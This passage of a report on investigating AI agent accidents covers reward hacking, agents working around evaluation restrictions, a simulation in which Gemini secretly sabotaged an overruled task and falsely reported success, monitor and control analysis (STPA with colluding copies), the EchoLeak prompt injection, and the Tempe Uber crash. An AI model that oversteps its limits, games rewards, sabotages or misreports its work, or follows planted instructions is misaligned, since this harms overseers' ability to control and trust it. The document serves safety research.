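Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. The company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so we don't know how common they are (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

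### What the model chose and what people had allowed

An investigator has to distinguish the model's choice from the permissions and instructions that people gave it. Replit's agent was instructed to change nothing but had permission to delete the live database. Claude Haiku 4.5 had permission to submit forms, and its instructions did not forbid this, though they did prohibit logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the instructions left that judgement to the model.

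The model contributed by inventing a witness statement and sending it to the police when it could have chosen a harmless task on the same page. At the university, someone else's mistake also contributed, because the server should not have allowed access to its files.

Removing the permission to delete live data would have stopped Replit's agent from doing so, whatever it chose to do. A clearer instruction is less certain to work, as the code freeze showed. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of its cases if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But it notes that people give models vague tasks every day, so a model has to behave acceptably without perfect instructions.

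Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. It is also changing its training and has built a tool that blocked every case Anthropic described. Because the tool was built in response to known cases, it may still miss new ones.

### Reward hacking

A model might work around a restriction because training has rewarded it for doing so. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, and it is much older than language models. In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures by selecting the fastest, and had to stop them from gaining speed by falling over. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same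 three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored higher on average than human players.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming, where software can score the result. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever a test program reports success. It can write correct code, or it can insert a command that ends the test program early and reports success. If the scoring software cannot distinguish the two, training reinforces both, and the second is often easier. Park explains that a model rewarded for using a loophole in training may look for loopholes elsewhere.

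Some experimental evidence suggests that the effects can spread well beyond the original task. International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper on an experimental model trained on real programming tasks from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

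Anthropic looks for reward hacking during training and filters it out. It also tests models for reward hacking before release, as the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes, but has acknowledged that the problem becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Reward hacking is a plausible explanation for much of the persistence on real websites, but that does not establish that it caused a particular action. An investigator would need to find training tasks that rewarded similar behavior, and preferably show that a model trained without them behaves better.

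### Why search defeats rare weaknesses

If each attempt finds a weakness with probability *p*, it misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a weakness that one attempt in a thousand would find, this gives:

| Attempts | Probability of finding it |
|---|---|
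| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These numbers of attempts are realistic, because Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, and one run can include many attempts to get past an obstacle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various misconfigurations in the company's sandboxes without compromising any system outside them, but that in the same summer OpenAI models under evaluation got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

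The same arithmetic shows how little a few test runs can reveal. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79 percent chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

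The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose that 1 percent of attempts succeed on average. If every attempt on every sandbox has the same independent 1 percent chance, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts on a sandbox succeeds is 63 percent. But the average would also be 1 percent if one sandbox in a hundred had a hole that the model always found on its first attempt and the rest had none. In that case, the probability of success on a randomly chosen sandbox would be 1 percent whether the model made one attempt or a hundred.

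Within a run, the formula can instead underestimate the risk if it is based on the first attempt, because an agent learns from each step and may be more likely to succeed at the next. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could find the injection flaw at the university only after it had copied the code. A monitor that ends the run after the first suspicious action lowers the risk by keeping *n* small.

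Copies of one model are an important case of dependence because their shared weights tend to produce the same mistakes. In one of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real target. Shared mistakes matter most when developers use copies of a model to check each other's work. If every copy overlooks the same dangerous step, several copies protect no better than one, as with Ariane 5's two identical reference units. In practice, the copies' mistakes overlap only partly, because their runs vary by chance.

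### Records that an agent can change

An agent that can edit files may alter the evidence of its own actions, deliberately or not, which the Therac-25 could not have done even if it had kept an audit trail. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback function restores the whole development environment, including the context of the conversation with the AI. Using it to recover a lost database could therefore remove part of the record of how the agent lost it. The screenshots Lemkin had posted would survive such a rollback.

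AI systems have deliberately concealed their actions in simulations. Lynch and colleagues placed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove certain internal representations from another model. In the simulated records, Gemini had objected and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini substituted a file of zeros for the file that specified what to remove. The job ran for three hours, changed nothing of importance and left logs that indicated success. Gemini then reported a successful run and revealed the substitution only when the project leader asked directly whether anyone had made local changes.

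Gemini intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so once. Ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs, although many of them intervened openly without permission. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce secret intervention, so these rates do not predict how often it happens in ordinary use. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. In the real cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

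An investigator cannot assume that a run was normal just because its log looks normal. The logs in the simulation were accurate in the narrow sense that the job finished without an error.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

Developers increasingly divide a task among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of Claude agents acts as safely as a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

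The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody unnecessarily, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445. The researchers designed the task this way to see which goal the agents would give up.

In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, who could not send each other messages. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot predict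 a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. They used another Claude model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24.1 percentage points higher than the team on the sepsis task. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank by 84 percent, to 3.9 points.

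This does not prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the researchers observed them without controlling them. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The experiments with remedies are more direct evidence. Mutual review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

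An investigator who reads each agent's transcript separately could conclude that every agent did its job. Similarly, the Mars Polar Lander's legs and software both worked as specified.

### Is an agent more like software or a human operator?

A sceptic could say that an agent is ordinary software with a poor specification. Flawed requirements caused accidents long before agents existed, and an instruction that doesn't mention forms looks like another example. Replit also separated its databases, a repair that software engineers had known about for decades.

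This explains the permissions well but the choices less well. When conventional software fails because of a bad requirement, correcting the requirement and the code removes the failure. Replit's agent had the right requirement, in plain English, and did not follow it. The specification also cannot explain why Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 runs of the British exercise and not in the other 34. No specification can list every forbidden action, because nobody can foresee them all. Developers therefore train models to behave acceptably in situations the instructions don't cover, and a failure of that training is a separate cause for an investigator to consider.

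Others would compare an agent to a human operator, who also interprets vague instructions and improvises when something goes wrong. The results on teams give this comparison some support, since naming someone responsible, a familiar remedy in human organisations, also worked on agents. But an agent's account of an accident is less reliable than a person's. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler remembered her keystrokes correctly, whereas the Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" may not describe anything that happened during the deletion. Human operators also vary in ways that copies of a model do not, so one operator's bad habit does not appear in thousands of workplaces on the same day.

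An investigator with a complete transcript and access to the model can restart an agent many times from the moment before a mistake, which nobody can do with a human operator. Neither the comparison with an operator nor the one with conventional software covers the whole system, so an investigation has to examine the harness and permissions as software and the agent's choices separately.

| | Fixed code | Learned system | Agent |
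|---|---|---|---|
| **Location of cause** | Code, specification or design | Also the training data, the reward or the weights | Also the agent's choices, its instructions and its permissions |
| **Repeatability** | The same inputs and timing normally reproduce the failure | The same input can give a different output | A rerun can take a different course, and the outside world may have changed |
| **Independence of failures** | Identical copies fail together under the same conditions | Copies tend to fail on the same inputs, but not every time | Copies share tendencies, attempts build on each other, and agents in a team affect one another |
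| **Evidence** | Readable code, logs and stored memory | Inputs, outputs and training records; weights that people can rarely interpret | Transcripts and the logs of affected systems, some of which the agent may be able to change |
| **Repair** | Correct the code or specification, or add a physical safeguard | Retrain or restore an earlier model, and test the conditions that were missing | Restrict permissions, clarify instructions and change the training, then test over many runs |

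## Which theories of accidents fit AI systems?

An investigator who examines a system's code, permissions and choices will find many things that could have gone differently, and must decide which of them matter and when to stop looking. Theories of accidents can help, because each theory explains in general how accidents happen and so directs attention to some causes and away from others. Researchers developed the main theories for factories, power stations, aircraft and spacecraft, so the theories are worth checking against an accident that involved a learned system.

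### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, was being driven by an experimental system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added to it. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

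The car was going 44 mph when its sensors first detected the woman, about 350 feet ahead. From then on, the system's label for her kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
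| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It could predict a path from an object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After each change, it treated the woman as a new object, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

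With 1.2 seconds left, the system predicted a collision. Uber had limited automatic braking to about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity and had limited how quickly it could build up. If a situation required harder or faster braking, the system delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the system still could not avoid the crash within its limits, and it was not designed to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

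The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

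The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The group had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

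### A chain of events

The oldest theory describes an accident as a chain in which each event causes the next. Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of industrial safety whose main book appeared in 1931, compared the events to a row of dominoes. Removing one domino keeps the ones after it from falling.

In the Tempe crash, the chain of events runs from the operator's glance at her phone through the changing labels and the one-second delay to the impact. Investigators need this sequence whatever theory they prefer, because it shows what could still have been done at each moment. But they have to choose where the chain starts and which link to call the cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Someone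 who started the chain in 2017 could equally have named the decision to remove the second operator as the cause.

The choice has consequences, and prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe her as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of a larger system. This doesn't excuse her, since she was breaking a company rule and, by the NTSB's estimate, could probably have prevented the death by paying attention. But the NTSB notes that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so another operator might well have stopped watching too.

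A chain also poorly represents conditions that only make an accident more likely. A presentation on the website of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives smoking as an example. Not everyone who gets lung cancer smokes, so by strict chain logic smoking does not cause it. Similarly, a company can go years without a safety plan and have no crash.

### Layers of defence

The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people on the spot, such as a driver looking away. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, which designers or managers created long before the accident.

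This picture explains why no single failure was enough to cause the death in Tempe. The driving system, the Volvo's brakes, the operator and a second person could each have prevented it, and Uber had removed two of these four defences before the drive began. The NTSB similarly writes of "layers of safety redundancy".

The picture of layered defences can also mislead, because multiplying the layers' failure rates understates the risk when failures share a cause. Suppose that three layers each fail 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that 10 percent of each layer's failures come from a common cause that disables all three at once. That cause occurs with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The other failures, at 0.9 percent per layer, coincide with a probability of 0.009³, which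 is less than one in a million and adds little to the total. All three layers therefore fail together about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

A fourth layer would lower the figure that assumes independent failures to one in a hundred million. If the common cause disabled the new layer too, the realistic figure would stay at one in a thousand. Reducing the share of common-cause failures from 10 percent to 1 percent would help more, lowering the realistic figure to about one in ten thousand. When copies of a model check each other's work, their shared weights are a common cause of failure.

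The safety layers in the Tempe crash depended on each other in two ways. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, so it did not fail at random. Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that layers fail at random. The operator's attention also depended on how well the system drove. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in automation that rarely fails.

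Suppose a driving system needs its operator to intervene in an emergency once every 1,000 miles, and the operator misses one emergency in ten. The result is one crash every 10,000 miles. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable but the operator gets bored and misses eight emergencies in ten, the distance between crashes rises by only 25%, to 12,500 miles.

### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

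The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, which he called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way that no one foresaw. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that safety devices can increase the risk, because each device adds new interactions.

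Parts of the Tempe crash fit this description. Discarding old positions and changing an uncertain label may each seem harmless, but together they kept the car from recognizing a moving person. The conflict between the two braking systems shows how a safety device can add an interaction.

The coupling was also tight, but partly by design. The car travelled about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had immediately braked at the system's maximum, it would have hit the woman at about 18 mph instead of 39, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. But the system could increase its braking only gradually, so the impact speed would have been over 30 mph even without the one-second delay. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the rate at which braking could increase.

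The crash was foreseeable, however. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The complexity that had justified switching off the Volvo's own braking system was also a solvable engineering problem. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority.

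Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied to Perrow by studying organisations that operate hazardous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. These high-reliability organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, have people check each other's work and investigate failures to improve the system instead of punishing someone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. A high-reliability organisation would also have asked whether the job itself made operators stop paying attention, especially since infrequent checks had found so many violations.

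Kroll and colleagues point to a software version of this approach, site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds that amount, they delay launching new features. This gives engineers an argument against commercial pressure. But the method was designed for outages, where some failure is acceptable, and it depends on managers sticking to what they agreed.

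High-reliability theory describes good organisations better than it explains how to create them. Kroll and colleagues warn that companies cannot install a safety culture like an operating system, and that an official critic without independence or influence may only appear to provide scrutiny. A good safety record may also be partly due to luck, which makes it hard to tell which habits produced it.

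### Drift towards danger

Perrow's theory concerns how a system is built, but systems also change. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that people at work are under constant pressure to find easier and cheaper ways to do their jobs, and that this gradually pushes the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. Nobody can see exactly where the limit is, and each step seems reasonable because the previous one caused no harm.

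The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process, which she called the normalisation of deviance, behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. People at NASA and its contractor came to accept signs of damage as normal because earlier flights had returned safely. Kroll and colleagues recount that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold but could not control the decision.

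Uber's change from two people to one fits this pattern. The company had a reason, since a new tablet had simplified the second person's work, and about five months went by without a serious crash. The operator's behaviour fits too. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing had happened.

But drift implies that an organisation was once safer. Uber founded the group only in 2015, and the NTSB mostly describes missing safety practices, without showing that they had existed earlier. The theory also gives little guidance on when to stop. A manager in October 2017 could have known that removing a person reduced the margin of safety, but not how much was left.

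Rasmussen's work led to AcciMap, a diagram that arranges contributing factors by level, from government down to workers and equipment. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists it among the four systems methods that accident researchers have used most widely since 2000. In *Why do work systems fail*, the safety researcher Gemma Read uses similar levels and presents the Tempe crash as an example of several interacting factors. An AcciMap makes it harder to overlook regulators and managers, but it doesn't explain how a decision at one level affected the next.

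### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), focuses on those connections. She attributes accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behaviour" (quoted in Diemert and Weber, 2023, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*). A constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to be safe, such as keeping a minimum distance between the car and people on the road.

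A controller is anything that enforces constraints, whether a person, a program, a company or a government agency. It issues control actions, such as a braking command or a company rule, and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, its picture of whatever it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. Uber's driving system carried out its program correctly, but its process model represented a walking woman as a stationary object.

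CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's investigation method based on this theory. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that investigators have applied it to the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. The NTSB's report on Tempe contains most of the information that CAST's five steps require, although it does not follow the method.

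Investigators first define the losses and hazards. In Tempe, the loss was a woman's life, and the hazard was a car moving towards a person without slowing enough to avoid her. The matching constraint is that the car must detect and avoid people on the road. At this stage, investigators also record what happened and list the questions it raises, without assigning blame.

In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. In Tempe, the driving system and the operator both controlled the car. Uber's managers controlled them through design decisions, rules and training. Arizona and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) were supposed to oversee the company.

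In the third step, investigators examine what each controller did, how it understood the situation and why its actions made sense at the time. The entries below on what people and agencies believed are partly inferences from their actions.

| Controller | What it did | Picture of the situation | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Held back for a second, then slowed gently | An object that was stationary or following its lane; an operator ready to take over | The woman's earlier positions; whether the operator was watching |
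| Operator | Watched a show | A familiar route that the system could handle | Any alert before the last 0.2 seconds |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second person and rarely checked recordings | One trained person could do both jobs | How often operators looked away |
| Arizona and NHTSA | Allowed testing without reviewing its safety | Companies would manage their own risks | Companies' plans for inattentive operators |

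The fourth step looks for flaws in the structure as a whole. The most serious one in Tempe was that the driving system and the operator each served as the other's backup. For one second, the design left the emergency to the operator without alerting her, while she was probably relying on the system. Neither was controlling the car's response to the pedestrian in that second, although both could have braked. Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Uber's trainers prepared operators for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, but the driving system's design did not account for them.

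In the fifth step, investigators recommend changes to repair these flaws. The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application before testing automated cars, and to have experts review it. The application would have to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require safety reports and evaluate them.

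By then, Uber had already made several repairs. The driving system now kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's label, and the Volvo's built-in automatic braking stayed active. Each car again carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, though this was the case the engineers knew best. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 before the crash.

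CAST finds more that can be repaired than the other theories do, but it doesn't rank its findings. The operator's phone and NHTSA's voluntary guidance appear in the same table, though the first had a far more direct effect. CAST also treats a learned component largely as a black box. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the wrong labels to the design's neglect of pedestrians away from crosswalks, and in another to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Neither explains why the label kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". CAST can show that the rest of the system should have tolerated such errors, but investigators need other methods to explain them.

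### Looking for hazards before the accident

Analysts can apply the same theory before anything goes wrong, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Like CAST, STPA starts with losses, hazards and a control structure. The analysts then ask how each control action could become unsafe and what could cause that.

Mylius tried this on a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for its research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The loss to be prevented is the theft of confidential code. One control action is that the company's safety team shuts the agent down. STPA examines four ways in which any action can be unsafe:

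1. Nobody takes it, so the agent keeps running during a real leak.
2. Someone takes it when it does harm, such as shutting down an agent that has leaked nothing.
3. It comes at the wrong time, for example after the code has gone.
4. It lasts too long or too short a time, so the agent stays off after the problem has been solved.

Mylius then suggests that a shutdown might come too late because the team is under pressure to finish important research or lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. In other parts of the analysis, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve bad work, and a memory reset fails because of a bug and nobody checks that it worked. The scenario also includes a second copy of the agent as a safeguard to check the first, but Mylius notes that the two might collude, which would be a common cause of failure in the sense of the earlier calculation.

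The analysis made several risks explicit that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario had not. This is modest evidence for the method, because the earlier argument was only a sketch and was not meant to be complete. Mylius accepts that other structured methods might have found the same risks. In a more practical pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery, they judged, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But they made that judgement in hindsight, and John Thomas co-wrote both the pilot study and the STPA handbook.

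STPA needs some changes for AI systems. Rismani and colleagues applied it to a program that adjusts insulin doses, to image generators, and to the sepsis warning system for premature babies. They found that the basic steps worked for all three, but that opaque models and complex outputs needed extra attention. People also disagree about what counts as a loss. They may dispute the harm done by a generated picture, for example, whereas everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash.

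Agents that can write and execute their own commands add a further difficulty. They belong in the hardest class in Diemert and Weber's classification of systems that change their own behaviour while running. In the easiest safety-critical class, the system chooses from a fixed list of options that engineers have already shown to be safe in all conditions. In the hardest, there is no such list, or engineers cannot show in advance that the listed options are safe, so the system must assess each option as it runs.

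*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to loss of control, a risk that AI researchers often discuss. The paper quotes the International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In STAMP, control is lost whenever a system breaks its safety constraints, so the Tempe crash counts even though it falls outside the report's definition. This broader definition lets engineers study dramatic and everyday failures with the same tools. The paper provides questions about AI for each part of a control loop, such as the controller's process model, its sensors and any delays.

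The framework covers only a simple loop with one controller. It excludes teams of agents, systems that modify themselves, control shared between people and AI, and alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the right goals. Sharing control between a person and a machine was the central flaw in the Tempe crash, so the framework in its present form would not fully cover even that case.

Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP but warn that it can create false confidence. An analysis is valid only inside the boundary its analysts draw, and a very detailed analysis may persuade people that a system that passes it is safe. Mylius, for example, places the internet outside the boundary, which is reasonable for a demonstration. But when Claude Mythos Preview broke into a university's server, the weakness was on someone else's machine. An analysis with the same boundary would have had to treat that weakness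 as part of the surroundings, even though the agent could use it.

### Are AI accidents "normal"?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, applied Perrow's theory to AI in his 2018 paper *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*. The case for applying it has since become stronger in some respects. A large model's entangled weights are a clear example of interactive complexity, and so is the way OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o combined to make it sycophantic. Coupling is tight when an agent runs successive commands faster than a person can read them. It is also tight when one model serves millions of people, because a faulty update can reach them all within days.

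The main objection to normal accident theory is that people often knew about the danger. Kroll and colleagues argue that before disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger, organisations knew the risks but had social, political and economic reasons not to act. They call it a misconception that these disasters were freak events caused by unforeseeable interactions. The Tempe crash supports their view, as does Replit's deleted database, which a familiar precaution would have protected. Calling these accidents normal would make them seem harder to prevent than they were.

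Perrow did not mean the word as an excuse. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because no management could make them safe enough. His critics think better organisation and added controls can help. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson, who holds that a new control reduces risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is best. Replit, for example, separated its databases, which made an agent's mistakes less dangerous without adding another monitor that could fail.

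The dispute is hard to settle with evidence because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and almost any system looks complex after an accident. For a single accident, an investigator can ask whether anyone had identified the hazard beforehand and whether there was a practical way to remove it. In Tempe, the answer to both questions is yes. For GPT-4o it is less clear, because the testers' warnings were vague. Perrow's theory fits best where even a diligent developer would not have known what to test. The number of AI accidents of that kind is unknown, and investigations that stop at the first human error or software bug cannot help establish it.

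## What evidence does an investigation of an AI agent need?

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's car recorded it. An investigator of an AI agent needs a similar record, as well as everything the agent read, because a sentence in an email or on a web page can change what the agent does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which causes to consider and which records can confirm or rule out each one.

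### Three groups of causes

System factors are features of an agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data, the human feedback and learning methods used in training, the harness, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. In May 2025, for example, a change to its system prompt made xAI's chatbot Grok bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

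Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be vague, a tool may be unavailable or give the agent more power than it needs, and information may be missing, false or malicious. In a prompt injection, for example, someone plants text that the model treats as an instruction.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and illustrate them with an agent that adds payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, or fail to understand that subscribers pay repeatedly. It might build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out error handling. The categories describe observable behaviour and do not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

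A cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, and in this framework it results from system and contextual factors. Investigators who find that an agent misread a page therefore have reason to keep looking, since the page may have been garbled or the agent's training inadequate.

### A wrong purchase

Suppose the hospital in the dosing example has an agent that buys equipment. A nurse asks it for a scale for the children's ward, and it orders one that sends weights in pounds. At least four explanations are possible:

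| Explanation | Deciding record | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction | The nurse's request and the system prompt | Neither mentioned kilograms |
| Planted instruction | The seller's page exactly as the agent received it | Hidden text telling agents to choose this scale |
| Tool fault | The tool's responses and the shop's own order record | The search tool gave the wrong unit, or the shop registered a different product from the one the agent ordered |
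| Misreading | All of these records, plus the agent's reasoning and actions | The nurse asked for kilograms, the page said pounds, and the agent ordered the scale anyway |

The order looks the same in every case. A misreading is the hardest to establish because the investigator has to rule out the other three. The agent's chain of thought may help, for instance if it contains the false statement that the ward works in pounds, but it may not reflect what drove the action. Two causes can also contribute together, for example if the nurse did not mention the unit and the page contained planted text.

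In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts do not show whether Copilot misidentified the hidden text as a user request or identified it as malicious but followed it anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

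### What to record

Ezell and colleagues divide the information an investigation needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. An activity log should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the harness. If the harness shortened the seller's page and cut the line about units, that line never reached the model, but a log of only the original page would make it look as if the model had misread it.

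An investigation needs system documentation, including the exact model version, the training methods and a change log that can show whether an update came just before the problem. It also needs information about the agent's tools, including their versions, how the agent got access to them, and their state before, during and after the run, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The activity log may not contain all of this. For example, screenshots from an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

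These categories cover the agent better than the organisation that uses it. In Tempe, the decision to remove the second operator was as important as anything in the car's data. Sidhu and colleagues therefore also want companies to record approvals, changes to safeguards and changes in who oversees the system. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that investigators ask whether the company ignored warnings from tests or used the agent for something it was not designed to do.

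### What a faithful rerun requires

An investigator who suspects planted text would like to delete it and see whether the agent still buys the wrong scale. To start the rerun from the same conditions, someone must have saved:

- the exact versions of the model and the harness
- the complete instructions, including the system prompt and any text the harness added
- everything the tools returned, in order
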